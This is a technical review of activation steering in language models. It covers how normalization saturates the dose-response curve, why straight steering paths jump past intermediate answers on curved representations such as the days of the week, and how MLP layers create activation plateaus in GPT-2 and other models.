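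A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to g = 0.31, where the saturation curve is still almost straight, so normalization doesn't explain the sharp switch from adding to multiplying. The flat part of the curve lies mostly at doses where the output no longer makes sense. Even at g = 1.5, where the cosine is 0.83, the slope is still about a sixth of its initial value. If a response levels off while the text is still fluent, the levelling off probably has another cause.

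Liu located the collapse by pushing activations along the output vectors of 24 randomly chosen neurons per model and measuring how repetitive the text became. On average, the text collapsed at values of g between 1.37 and 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models, but at 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. Liu attributes the difference to a single dimension that accounts for nearly all of the length of Gemma's activations. Their participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions share the length, is 1.1, compared with 5 to 184 in the other models. If the ratio is defined in the usual way, the remaining dimensions combined have only about 22% of the activation's length. A push of 0.31 times the whole activation is then about 1.4 times as long as everything outside the dominant dimension, so by that measure Gemma collapses at about the same dose as the others. This is a rough estimate for one unusual model, and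 across eight models the correlation between the participation ratio and the collapse dose was not significant.

Liu could predict the end of the window where the model collapses better than the end where behaviour changes. For fifteen further neurons, predictions of the cosine at collapse, based on the weights and one ordinary run of the model, were off by 0.14 on average. Liu had to measure the dose at which behaviour changes, and attempts to predict it from responses to small doses failed.

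Gemma also normalizes the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, which creates a different kind of plateau. When Liu set the activations of four Gemma neurons as high as 80, the cosine never exceeded 0.19, and the text stayed coherent. Adding the same vectors directly to the stream raised the cosine to about 0.9. Someone who only increased the neurons' activations could wrongly conclude that the components reading the stream had saturated, when normalization had kept the larger displacement from reaching them.

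*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found a similar bottleneck by changing where steering vectors were inserted. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors trained for layers 23 and 24 worked less well than those for neighbouring layers. Inserting a vector just after layer 25's input normalization largely restored performance, which suggests that this normalization was limiting the effect.

The shape of the response depends on more than the size of the push relative to the activation. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three different shapes for five traits in one model. For two traits, the effect grew until the output abruptly collapsed. For a third, moderate doses made performance worse and high doses produced a new, stable behaviour. For the other two, the push only suppressed what the model normally did. The paper concludes that coherence depends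 on the direction of a push as well as its size. One of its examples is weak evidence for this, because the vector that broke the text at a coefficient of 3 was 2.7 times as long as the one that didn't, so it pushed the activation 2.7 times as far. The differences in shape are harder to explain by size.

### The limit of a very large push

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens to a whole transformer as the coefficient grows without limit. Suppose they add αv at some layer, at every position of the prompt. After the last layer, the residual stream is

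h + αv + R(α)

where h is the original activation at the steered layer and R(α) is the sum of everything that the later layers add. The push itself reaches the end unchanged, because layers only add to the stream.

The sum R(α) does depend on the push, but it can't grow indefinitely. Every later layer normalizes its input, so however large α becomes, the attention and MLP computations get vectors from the same bounded surface. Their outputs are therefore bounded too, and so is the sum over a fixed number of layers. Meanwhile αv keeps growing, until the other two terms make almost no difference to the direction of the total. The final normalization discards the length, and the logits approach

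LN(v) Wᵀ

where LN is the final normalization and W is the output matrix. For large negative α, the limit is LN(−v) Wᵀ. (With LayerNorm, v must not be a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1), since LayerNorm would remove it entirely.) Neither the prompt nor any layer between the push and the output appears in this limit. The model gives the same distribution over next tokens whatever the text.

When αv is ten times as long as h + R(α), the final direction lies within 6° of its limit, v. This comparison includes everything else in the stream at the end of the network, and Gupta and colleagues found that activations grow longer from layer to layer. A push much longer than the activation at an early layer may therefore still be small compared with what later layers add. In that case, the logits level off at a higher dose than one would expect from g at the steered layer.

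The cross-entropy measurements support the proposition. If the output no longer depends on the text at large doses, the average cross-entropy must settle at a constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured it on a million tokens of web text and found that it rose as the dose moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. In their simplified model, which has no normalization, it would keep rising because the logits move apart without limit. The plateau is therefore evidence against linear logits at high doses. Other kinds of saturation in the later layers could also produce a plateau, but the proposition implies a specific height for it, because v, the final normalization and the output matrix determine the limiting distribution. Comparing the measured height with that value would be a stricter test.

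### Doses in units of activation length

Because the response depends on g, the same raw coefficient can put two models at quite different points on the curve. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) show how this can distort a comparison. They steered Qwen3 models towards concepts such as Paris, using the same raw coefficient and a fixed layer, and measured the probability of the first target token. The effect grew steadily from the model with 0.6 billion parameters to the one with 14 billion, so it looked like an ability that emerges with scale.

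The raw pushes ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation's length, with no regular relation to model size. Wu and colleagues then set each push as a share of that length, measured how much more likely words for the target concept became than words for a control concept (Paris against Tokyo, for example), and chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts. With these three changes, the clear growth with model size disappeared. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling in size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so moderate growth remains possible. Any one of these changes alone was enough to remove the trend, so the units were only part of the problem.

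With the corrected units, Wu and colleagues could plot the response over a wider range of doses, from zero to eight times the activation's length. Within each model, the effect followed an inverted U, peaking at a low to intermediate dose. The original comparison had covered only the lowest doses, where the cosine with v is nearly proportional to the dose, so a model given a 27% push gets more than twice the rotation of one given a 12% push.

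Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to strong steering degrading the output distribution. Normalization could also contribute. At moderate doses, later layers may amplify the concept through R(α), but at very large doses αv is so much larger than their contribution that only the direct effect of v on the logits remains.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even the corrected units don't guarantee that two models get equivalent doses. For example, Gemma collapsed early in the single-neuron experiments, where the same share of the activation's length had a far greater effect than in Llama.

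### Telling normalization from other causes

If normalization causes a plateau, the plateau should appear at large doses and in the logits, before softmax. The same very large push should also produce nearly the same distribution over next tokens for different prompts, such as a recipe and a legal question. If each prompt levels off at a different output, the push does not yet outweigh the rest of the activation, and something else must explain the plateau.

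Another test holds the activation's length fixed and sets the dose by the angle of rotation. All pushes from g = 4 to g = 100 fall between 76° and 89°, so a plateau across that whole range covers only 13° of rotation. A plateau that stretches from 30° to 60° can't come from this compression. Shrinking h + αv back to the original length of h is less informative, because it leaves the direction unchanged, so after normalization the next layer gets exactly the same input as with ordinary addition. Aparin and Gaintseva found that the two methods behaved very similarly at all strengths.

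Length still has some effect when the angle is fixed. At a cosine of 0.7 with the concept direction, Aparin and Gaintseva made activations 20% longer. Perplexity dropped sharply, while scores on the steered task changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that when the concept takes up so much of a fixed-length activation, less room is left for other information. Turning an activation to a cosine of 0.7 at fixed length shrinks the part perpendicular to the concept to about 71% of its original length, and the extra 20% brings it back to 86%. Normalization removes the extra length from the next layer's input, so the benefit must arise where later layers add their outputs to the stream.

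Normalization doesn't explain flat responses at small doses. The slope of the saturation curve is 1/(1 + g²)^(3/2), which is largest at g = 0, so the first small push turns the activation more than any later push of the same size. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also find flat regions around natural activations when they rotate the activations at constant length, which removes both the growth in length and the compression of the dose axis.

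There is an exception when the activation starts out pointing almost directly away from v. If c is the initial cosine between them, the general formula, which Liu also gives, is

cos = (c + g) / √(1 + 2cg + g²)

With c = −0.9, raising g from 0 to 0.25 changes the cosine by only 0.07, while a step of the same size centred on g = 0.9 changes it by 0.55. Normalization alone then produces a sigmoid curve with a flat start. For most of the neurons Liu measured, c was close to zero. For a steering vector built another way, measuring c before the sweep is enough to rule this case out.

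## Straight paths through curved representations

Normalization bends the response at large doses. Smaller doses can also make the answer jump, without any part of the model saturating, if the model represents the values of a quantity along a curve. Ordinary steering moves the activation in a straight line, so when the activations for the days of the week lie on a curve, steering moves the activation off that curve, to points that may not correspond to any day.

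### Curves that linear probes miss

Language models represent the days of the week as points roughly on a circle. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the circle to the training text, where "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with other days. Months also form a loop. Letters and ages, which have a first and a last value, form open curves.

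The values need not be evenly spaced. *CLT features sharpen the cyclical day of week manifold* reports that the weekend lies apart from midweek in activation space, although the days are more evenly spaced in the output probabilities. Equal steps around such a circle could produce plateaus of unequal width even without a threshold.

Researchers often look for a quantity with a linear probe, a linear function fitted to predict the quantity from the activation. A probe can succeed even if the representation is curved. If years were arranged along a spiral staircase, height would rise steadily with the year, so a probe could read the year from height alone. But pushing an activation straight up would change its height without moving it around the staircase, so it would end up off the stairs. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that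 control robots, makes the general point that a probe measures only a few directions and the curve can take any shape in the others.

One of those models represents the distance between gripper and target, a single number, along two nearly perpendicular directions. One direction is for distances below 15 cm and the other for distances from 15 to 70 cm, and together the activations trace an L. The researchers trained each probe to level off outside its range, but this doesn't explain the right angle, because the same procedure gave nearly parallel probes on artificial activations with only one distance direction (cosine 0.95, against 0.04 in the model). If someone pushed an activation along the long-range arm and past the corner of the L, the output of a component that reads short distances would barely change, and the response would appear to saturate.

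### A linear reader on a straight path

Suppose again that the reader is linear. On a straight path from one activation to another, with t running from 0 to 1, each logit is then a weighted average of its values at the two ends:

z_k(t) = (1 − t) · z_k(0) + t · z_k(1)

After softmax, the probability of token k is proportional to p_k(0)^(1−t) · p_k(1)^t. An answer can therefore be the most probable one partway along the path only if it is reasonably probable at both ends. Whether the days between Monday and Thursday meet this condition depends on how the model arranges the days.

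In a simple example, the seven days lie on a flat circle of radius 1, about 51° apart. Each day's score is 10 times the dot product between the activation and that day's position, and one token that isn't a weekday has a constant score of 3. The straight path from Monday to Thursday is a chord spanning 154°. It passes through every angle in between, so among the weekdays, Monday scores highest for the first 36% of the path, Tuesday from there to 50%, Wednesday to 64%, and Thursday for the rest. The days keep their order, but Tuesday and Wednesday each lead for only 14% of the path, compared with a third of the route around the circle.

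The chord also passes close to the centre. Its midpoint is only cos 77° = 0.22 from the centre, so all differences between the weekdays' scores shrink there to 22% of what they would be at the same angle on the circle. Tuesday and Wednesday each score 2.0 at the midpoint, below the unrelated token's constant score of 3.

If each day instead has its own direction at right angles to all the others, with the same factor of 10, Monday's score falls from 10 to 0 on the path from Monday to Thursday and Thursday's rises from 0 to 10. Tuesday and Wednesday stay at 0. At 40% of the path, Monday has a probability of 84% and Thursday 11%. At 60%, Monday has 11% and Thursday 84%.

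| Probabilities halfway | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Not a weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around the circle | <1% | 50% | 50% | <1% | <1% |
| Straight across the circle | 4% | 19% | 19% | 4% | 52% |
| Straight between separate directions | 46% | <1% | <1% | 46% | 6% |

The reader is linear in all three rows, so the flip from Monday to Thursday and the burst of unrelated tokens both come from the path. Normalization would restore the shrunken signal in the second row only if the circle made up most of the activation's length. If the rest of the activation is much longer, the total length barely changes along the chord and the signal stays small.

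Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, compare a straight path of this kind to an AND operation, because it favours outputs that are plausible at both ends. Between a context where "Paris" fits and one where "Berlin" fits, both names became less likely near the midpoint, while words that fit either context, such as "the" and "called", became more likely. In a model that matches images to captions, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" raised the probability of a picture of a black-and-white dog. Whether a straight path passes through a sensible intermediate answer therefore depends on whether some such answer suits both ends. Wednesday, for example, falls between Monday and Thursday, but it isn't a likely answer to a question whose answer is either of those days.

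### Llama between Monday and Thursday

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar questions about months, letters and ages, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt at layer 28, near the end of the network. They averaged the activations over all questions with the same correct answer to get one centroid per answer. They then kept the 64 dimensions in which the activations varied most and fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve, through the centroids.

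They built a second curve from the model's ordinary outputs, again using one average per answer, and grouped all tokens that weren't possible answers into a single category. This output curve served as the standard for what the model does without intervention.

For up to 50 pairs of values in each task, Wurgaft and colleagues moved from one centroid to the other in 50 steps, once in a straight line and once along the spline. At each step they put that point into the model's activations on 16 prompts, ran the remaining layers, and averaged the output probabilities. Along the spline, probability passed from each value to its neighbour in order. On the straight path it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, which they call teleportation. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single value. The real model therefore shows the effects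 seen in both toy cases.

To put a number on this, they measured how far each output distribution p was from the nearest distribution q on the output curve, using

distance = −log Σ_i √(p_i · q_i)

which is zero when p and q are identical. They call the sum over the 50 steps the energy of the path. Its first two columns in the table are averages over pairs.

| Task | Energy along the spline | Energy on the straight path | R² of the reverse search | R² of a straight line |
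|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight path had between 2.6 and 3.0 times the energy of the spline in every task.

The last two columns come from a test in the opposite direction, which the researchers call pullback. They began with a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line and could change only the 32 main dimensions. R² measures how closely the resulting path follows the spline, where 1 is a perfect match. In all four tasks, the search bent the line towards the spline, although the spline's shape was not part of its target.

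Ages fit least well, at 0.47. The search may account for part of the shortfall. It adjusted only ten points on its path and targeted the right output at 20 positions, while a route from age 36 to age 91 passes dozens of centroids and can bend at each. The spline also worked less well for ages, with an energy of 5.21, though a task with 91 possible answers leaves more room for error than one with seven. The match between the two curves is therefore least certain for numeric quantities.

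Teleportation also occurred when the order existed only in the prompt. The researchers assigned unrelated nouns to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and showed the model a random walk of 2,048 words over it. The activations formed a curved sheet with the grid's layout. Moving along the sheet in one direction changed the horizontal position and hardly affected the vertical one. Moving along a straight path again caused a jump between the endpoints.

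### Steering a belief about an average

A straight path can also change a property that nobody meant to steer. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so the researchers could read off the mean and standard deviation the model had inferred. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve.

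Linear probes distinguished nine values of the mean with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at layer 15. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs further up the scale, as one would expect if the direction that encodes the mean turns along the curve. When the researchers steered in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the outputs with a mean near 500 were much too spread out. Steering along a spline through the centroids largely kept the original spread. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, an independent reproduction, found the same contrast. Even with the original code, it could not reproduce how closely interpolated probes matched trained ones, but the steering result doesn't depend on that.

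The extra spread is harder to explain than the jumps between weekdays. The logarithm of a normal distribution is a parabola, and the average of two equally wide parabolas centred on 300 and 700 is a parabola of the same width centred on 500. If the model's outputs were exactly normal, a linear reader would therefore produce the intended distribution at the midpoint of a straight path, even though that path leaves the curve. Sarfati and colleagues steered last-layer activations, so only normalization and the output matrix came afterwards. Normalization would rescale all the logits together, and since the midpoint is usually shorter than the ends, it would scale them up and narrow the distribution.

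One possible source is the tails of the model's output distribution. In a normal distribution centred on 300 with a standard deviation of 100, the number 700 is about 3,000 times less likely than 300. Suppose the model makes it only 100 times less likely, and makes the same error for 300 when the distribution is centred on 700. Halfway along the straight path, 300 would then be 74% as likely as 500, instead of 14%, and the distribution would spread out. So even with a linear reader, the exact probability of an unlikely answer can hardly matter at either end of the path and still decide the output in the middle.

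A wide distribution can also be natural for the model. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in the prompt from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the mean of the model's distribution adjusted quickly, but its spread rose and took about 300 more numbers to settle. Ordinary text can therefore take the model off the curve of settled beliefs if it makes the model uncertain.

### Curvature and the length of the push

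A straight path between two points on a curve strays further from the curve when it cuts off more of it. On the circle of weekdays, the chord from one day to the next comes at most 10% closer to the centre than the circle itself, while a chord spanning three days comes up to 78% closer. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports the same for representations of personas, where straight and curved paths nearly coincide if the region between the endpoints is flat. The ratio of the distance along the surface to the straight-line distance indicates in advance whether the two paths will nearly coincide.

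In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the curvature directly. They placed two artificial groups of points on patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space and tried to move points from one group to the other. Their curved method maps the points into a space of polynomial features, adds a straight displacement there, and maps the result back. It was consistently better than straight steering at reaching the target group once the curvature parameter exceeded 8, and above 10 it strayed about a third as far from the surface.

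No model reads the points in this test, so it shows where they go but not what a model would do with them. Raising the curvature also makes each push longer relative to the sphere, because the sphere's radius is 10 divided by the curvature while the range of steering strengths stays the same. Raval and colleagues report that the curved method also beat straight steering in Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, and more clearly for concepts with more distorted distances. But their estimate of distortion also treats distances through regions with little data as longer, so it doesn't isolate curvature.

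A curved representation can still give a smooth dose-response curve. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts where an event runs between two months, such as January and March, and had it complete a second interval of the same length starting in May. They used ordinary differences of averages to steer towards an answer four months later, changing the inferred interval at layer 15 and the answer itself at layer 22. Both responses varied smoothly with the steering coefficient.

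This response was the logit of the target month minus the third-highest logit among all other tokens, taken as a median over prompts. It doesn't record which month the model would name at each dose, so the answer could have jumped straight to the target month, skipping the months between, while the curve stayed smooth. The push was also fairly short for a circle, since four months span 120° and the midpoint of that chord keeps half of the signal. One would have to plot the probabilities of all twelve months at the same doses to tell whether the model's answer changed smoothly or only the measure did.

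### How much the ordered transitions prove

Much of the contrast between the spline and the straight line follows from how Wurgaft and colleagues built the two paths. The spline from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday. The researchers chose a late layer so that the model would already have worked out the answer, and the average activation for "Wednesday" there should make the model answer "Wednesday". Moving along the spline is therefore almost certain to produce the days in order.

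In the toy case with separate directions, every day is equally far from every other, so the representation contains no order. A spline through the days would still give answers in whichever order it connected them, calendar or alphabetical, and equally smoothly in both cases. The researchers supplied the order themselves for letters and ages. For weekdays and months, they took it from the centroids' positions in the two main dimensions, so in those tasks the order is a finding about the model.

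The same reservation applies to the correlation they report between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve. It is 0.999 for both letters and ages, while straight-line distances between activations correlate with distances along the output curve at only 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. But the distance along an open curve between two points is the sum of the steps between them, so distances along any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order, with fairly even steps, will correlate strongly.

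The energy comparison is also uneven because steering along the spline replaced only the 64 main dimensions of each prompt's activation, whereas straight steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the straight path's extra energy may come from losing the other dimensions. A straight path within the same 64 dimensions would be a fairer comparison, and a spline through the centroids in shuffled order would show how much of the smoothness comes from just passing through them.

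Another experiment used a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The researchers calculated the "output" from the activation's distances to points on the fitted curve, so agreement between the two is partly built in. The frames are better evidence. Halfway along the straight path, the model drew a blurred or ambiguously placed car, and then the car jumped to its destination.

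The reverse search is harder to dismiss because it started with a straight line and still produced a curved path. A penalty on changes in length may have helped a little in three of the tasks, since activations are shorter in the middle of a straight path, but the weekday search worked as well without one. Even so, we would expect this result from a linear reader. Wednesday becomes the likely answer only where its score is high, and within the main dimensions of the activations, that region is probably near Wednesday's centroid. The experiments are good evidence that straight paths miss intermediate answers, but a reader without a threshold can explain the results.

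A curve may also have no effect on the output. Arora and colleagues found that the activations were also neatly organized by the interval between the second and third months in the prompt, which the task doesn't need. Removing that part of the activations hardly changed the model's accuracy. Pushing activations along such a curve could give a flat response because no later component that affects the answer reads it.

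### What a nonlinear reader still has to explain

With a linear reader, the log-odds between Monday and Thursday change evenly along a straight path, even while the answer stays at Monday. A final RMSNorm can stretch or shrink these log-odds, but it can't change which day is ahead. Researchers can therefore use the logits at both ends of the path to predict those in between. If the measured log-odds stay flat near the start and then change abruptly, the path alone can't explain the change, and the later layers must respond nonlinearly, either by damping small displacements or through a barrier between regions of activation space.

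A displacement much smaller than the gap between neighbouring values barely leaves a smooth curve, so a flat response to it must have a cause other than departure from the curve. So must a sudden jump during small steps along the spline itself, unless it coincides with an unusually long gap between two centroids.

For years and populations, path geometry can explain why a steered model skips answers, including some of the years missing from the staircases that Heinzerling and Inui found. It explains the widths of the steps less well, because a model may also space numbers unevenly along the curve, for example on a roughly logarithmic scale.

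## Flat regions around natural activations and the layers that make them

A small push away from a natural activation often has almost no effect on later layers. Researchers call the region where this happens an activation plateau, and past its edge the response rises steeply. Neither normalization nor a curved representation explains these plateaus. One theory holds that a network with many features needs them to work.

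### Interference between features

The theory starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so it can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If two feature directions have a small but nonzero dot product, the features interfere, because each one slightly changes the reading of the other when it is active.

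These small amounts add up. The dot product of two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, with either sign. Suppose 100 out of 20,000 features are active, each with strength 1. The dot product of the activation with an inactive feature's direction is then a sum of 100 such terms, typically about 0.36 instead of 0. For more than 50 of the inactive features the sum exceeds 1, so a linear reader couldn't separate them from active ones.

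Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out what a network can still compute under these conditions. They consider features that are either on (1) or off (0), with only a few on at once. A feature f has interference below ε if some read-off vector r satisfies

|r · a(x) − f(x)| < ε

for every input x, where a(x) is the activation. Their basic task is to compute the logical AND of every pair of features. A single ReLU neuron, which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero, can do this for one pair, because ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, that approach takes almost 500,000 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and read off an AND by averaging over all neurons connected to both. Since few features are on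 at once, the rest of each subset seldom interferes, and far fewer neurons are enough.

But the averages are slightly wrong, and the next layer computes with them, so errors can grow exponentially with depth. If each layer tripled the interference, an initial 0.02 would grow to 1.62 after four layers, which is more than the difference between on and off. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer, so half of the network's layers only remove errors. If the interference is small, an error-correcting layer divides it by a large factor and keeps the features the same. This works for up to roughly d^1.5 features in a network of width d, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 32,000 features for a width of 1,000.

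For a single feature, two ReLUs can do the job:

output = 2·ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.75)

| Reading x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who pushed an activation along this feature's direction would find an early plateau, a threshold at 0.25 and saturation from 0.75. The correcting layers in the proof share neurons among many features, but they too shrink small errors around 0 and 1.

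If a network works like this, the length of the plateau should depend on the direction of the push. A push along the feature reaches the threshold at a length of 0.25. A push in a random direction spreads over all the features, so each unit of length raises a typical reading by only 0.036 and the largest of 20,000 readings by about four times that. A random push therefore has to be about 1.7 long, seven times the length of a push along the feature, before any feature crosses its threshold.

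Hänni and colleagues note that real networks probably also have features with more than two values, which their theory doesn't cover. This is a serious gap for years, ages and populations, because a layer that pulled every reading to 0 or 1 would erase the difference between 1902 and 1950. If a model has a separate on-or-off feature for each decade, the theory implies a staircase-shaped response. If it arranges the years along a smooth curve, error correction could remove displacements away from the curve but would have to preserve displacements along it.

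### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, looked for signs of error correction in GPT-2 small. They took the activation of the last token in a 10-token text, early in the network, and moved it towards randomly chosen points, either in a straight line or by rotating it at constant length. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence. They did the same with artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of natural ones. The KL divergence barely changed until a natural activation had been rotated by 40°, but it rose immediately when they started from an artificial one.

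The flat start would mean little without this comparison, because KL divergence, like cross-entropy, starts flat in any smooth model. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a step-shaped KL curve even when they displaced the activation just before the output matrix, with no attention or MLP layers left to damp the change. But the choice of measure doesn't explain why natural activations have a longer flat start than artificial ones, because both groups also found this difference when they measured the distance between late-layer activations, which doesn't involve softmax.

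Heimersheim and Mendel then found that, from the same natural activation, a push towards another natural activation ended the plateau sooner than a push towards an artificial one. This fitted the theory, because the difference between two natural activations should consist of at most a few hundred features, while a random push spreads over many more.

In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a flaw in this second comparison. Each direction was the target minus the original activation, so every push also removed some of the original activation. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, neither of them the original, and repeated the measurement at layer 6 on about 2 million tokens. Pushes that subtracted the original activation changed the output more than pushes that didn't. Without that subtraction, natural and artificial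 directions had nearly the same effect, so the earlier result probably came from the subtraction. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report saying he is less confident in it.

This correction removed the main evidence that GPT-2 treats features differently from other directions, but it didn't affect the comparison between natural and artificial starting points. Heimersheim and Mendel had themselves warned that the plateaus might only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely on activations unlike those from real text.

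Other experiments with candidate features also gave the theory mixed support. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to break activations down into a small number of active features, each with its own direction. Lee and Heimersheim found that pushes along SAE directions always changed the output more than pushes in uniformly random directions. But compared with their improved baseline, the effect was larger for some SAEs and smaller for others. If the theory is right and GPT-2 computes with these features, we would expect the effect to be larger than the baseline for all of the SAEs.

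Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations by adding up SAE features. They matched the number and strength of the features in a natural activation, how often each feature occurs in text, and, in the most careful version, some of the angles between them. They measured how far they could push each activation before the final layer moved by a fixed distance. They could push natural activations furthest. The most careful synthetic ones did about as well as points from a normal distribution, and the simpler ones did worse. In the simplest form of the theory, any small set of active features should lie on a plateau. Since the synthetic activations fell short of the natural ones, either natural activations have further structure, such as features that usually occur together, or SAE features aren't the ones GPT-2 protects from errors.

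### How the regions change with training and size

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one natural activation to another. They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with a weighted average of the activations from two prompts. At 50 points between the two, they measured how far the last layer's output was from its starting value.

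Janiak and colleagues interpolated between the residual stream activations of pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. When they went from "The house at the end of the street was very" to the same sentence ending in "in", the model's output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. When they went from a sentence ending in "a cloud of mist" to one ending in "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They infer that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the model makes similar predictions, separated by sharp boundaries.

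Janiak and colleagues repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. In untrained models, the curves were almost straight. Averaging over pairs can't explain the trend, since they took the steepest slope of each curve before computing the median.

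The stable regions are also much larger than the pieces into which individual neurons divide the space, so a boundary between regions is not the threshold of a single neuron. In a ReLU network, the output is an exactly linear function of the input until a neuron crosses zero, which starts a new linear piece. Qwen2 has smooth gates instead of ReLUs, but one can still count their sign changes. In the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates changed sign between two prompts, while the output typically crossed only one boundary.

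Many of the regions may simply separate tokens, although Janiak and colleagues suggest that they correspond to differences in meaning. Among the book passages, the pairs with the flattest curves always ended in the same token. In one such pair, a fragment about the sale of furniture and another about someone striking up a tune both ended in "the". The pairs with the steepest jumps ended in different tokens. After a single layer, an activation probably still depends mainly on its own token, which would explain this pattern. Different tokens can share a region, as "mist" and "dust" do, but that pair was chosen by hand, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

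Janiak and colleagues saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception may depend on the Gemma version or the method.

### Which layers produce the plateaus

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They used pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and recorded the last token's activation for each at an early layer. They then moved from one activation to the other in small steps. At each step they turned the direction by an equal angle and changed the length evenly, since a straight path would have made the vector unusually short in the middle. For each step they ran the remaining layers and calculated

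relative distance = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

where x is the resulting output and A and B are the outputs for the two original prompts. The value is 0 at A and 1 at B. If the output moved evenly along a straight line from A to B, the plot would be a straight line. Some pairs did give nearly straight lines. Others gave a plateau near each end and a sharp rise between them.

When Shinkle and Heimersheim recorded the activation after each later layer instead of only at the end, they found that the curve changed gradually, with each layer flattening the ends a little and steepening the middle. When they started the interpolation later in the network, fewer layers remained to do this, and the plateaus were less flat. When they fixed the number of layers between the interpolation and the recording, plateaus appeared wherever the interpolation started, although early layers sharpened them more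 than late ones.

To find out which part of each layer was responsible, they reran the interpolation with every layer's attention output replaced by its average over all the steps, so that attention could not contribute to differences between steps. The curves hardly changed. When they did the same with the MLP outputs, the plateaus disappeared. Finlayson and colleagues, who worked with newer Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, also attribute error correction mainly to the MLP layers.

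Normalization could have contributed to the plateaus, because activations become somewhat shorter near the boundary, and the same displacement rotates a shorter activation more. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large in which other researchers had replaced LayerNorm with a linear operation. The curves were almost identical. That version had been trained with LayerNorm and then adjusted to work without it, so its MLPs may have taken over some of what LayerNorm did. Still, the result shows that a model can have plateaus without normalization.

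The last step was to measure how sensitive the MLPs are at each point on the path. The Jacobian of an MLP is the matrix that gives the change in each output for a tiny change in each input, and its norm summarizes the MLP's sensitivity. In layer after layer, the norm was highest at the boundary between the plateaus. The effects roughly multiply from one layer to the next. If each layer stretched the middle of the path only 10% more than the ends, the middle would be stretched 6.7 times as much as the ends after 20 layers and 28 times as much after 35.

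Dozens of MLPs with gently curved responses can together produce a sharp threshold in the final output, even if no single component has one. A search for the neuron or head that switches on at the critical dose might therefore find nothing.

### Isn't this just nonlinearity?

One could object that this result was predictable without an experiment, since a linear network can't produce a plateau and the MLPs contain most of a transformer's nonlinear functions, so freezing them was bound to remove the plateaus.

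But attention is nonlinear too. A head divides its attention among earlier tokens with a softmax, so if a push steadily raises one token's score, that token's share of attention follows a sigmoid, which is flat at both ends. Attention could therefore have produced the plateaus, and only the freezing experiment showed that it mostly doesn't in these examples.

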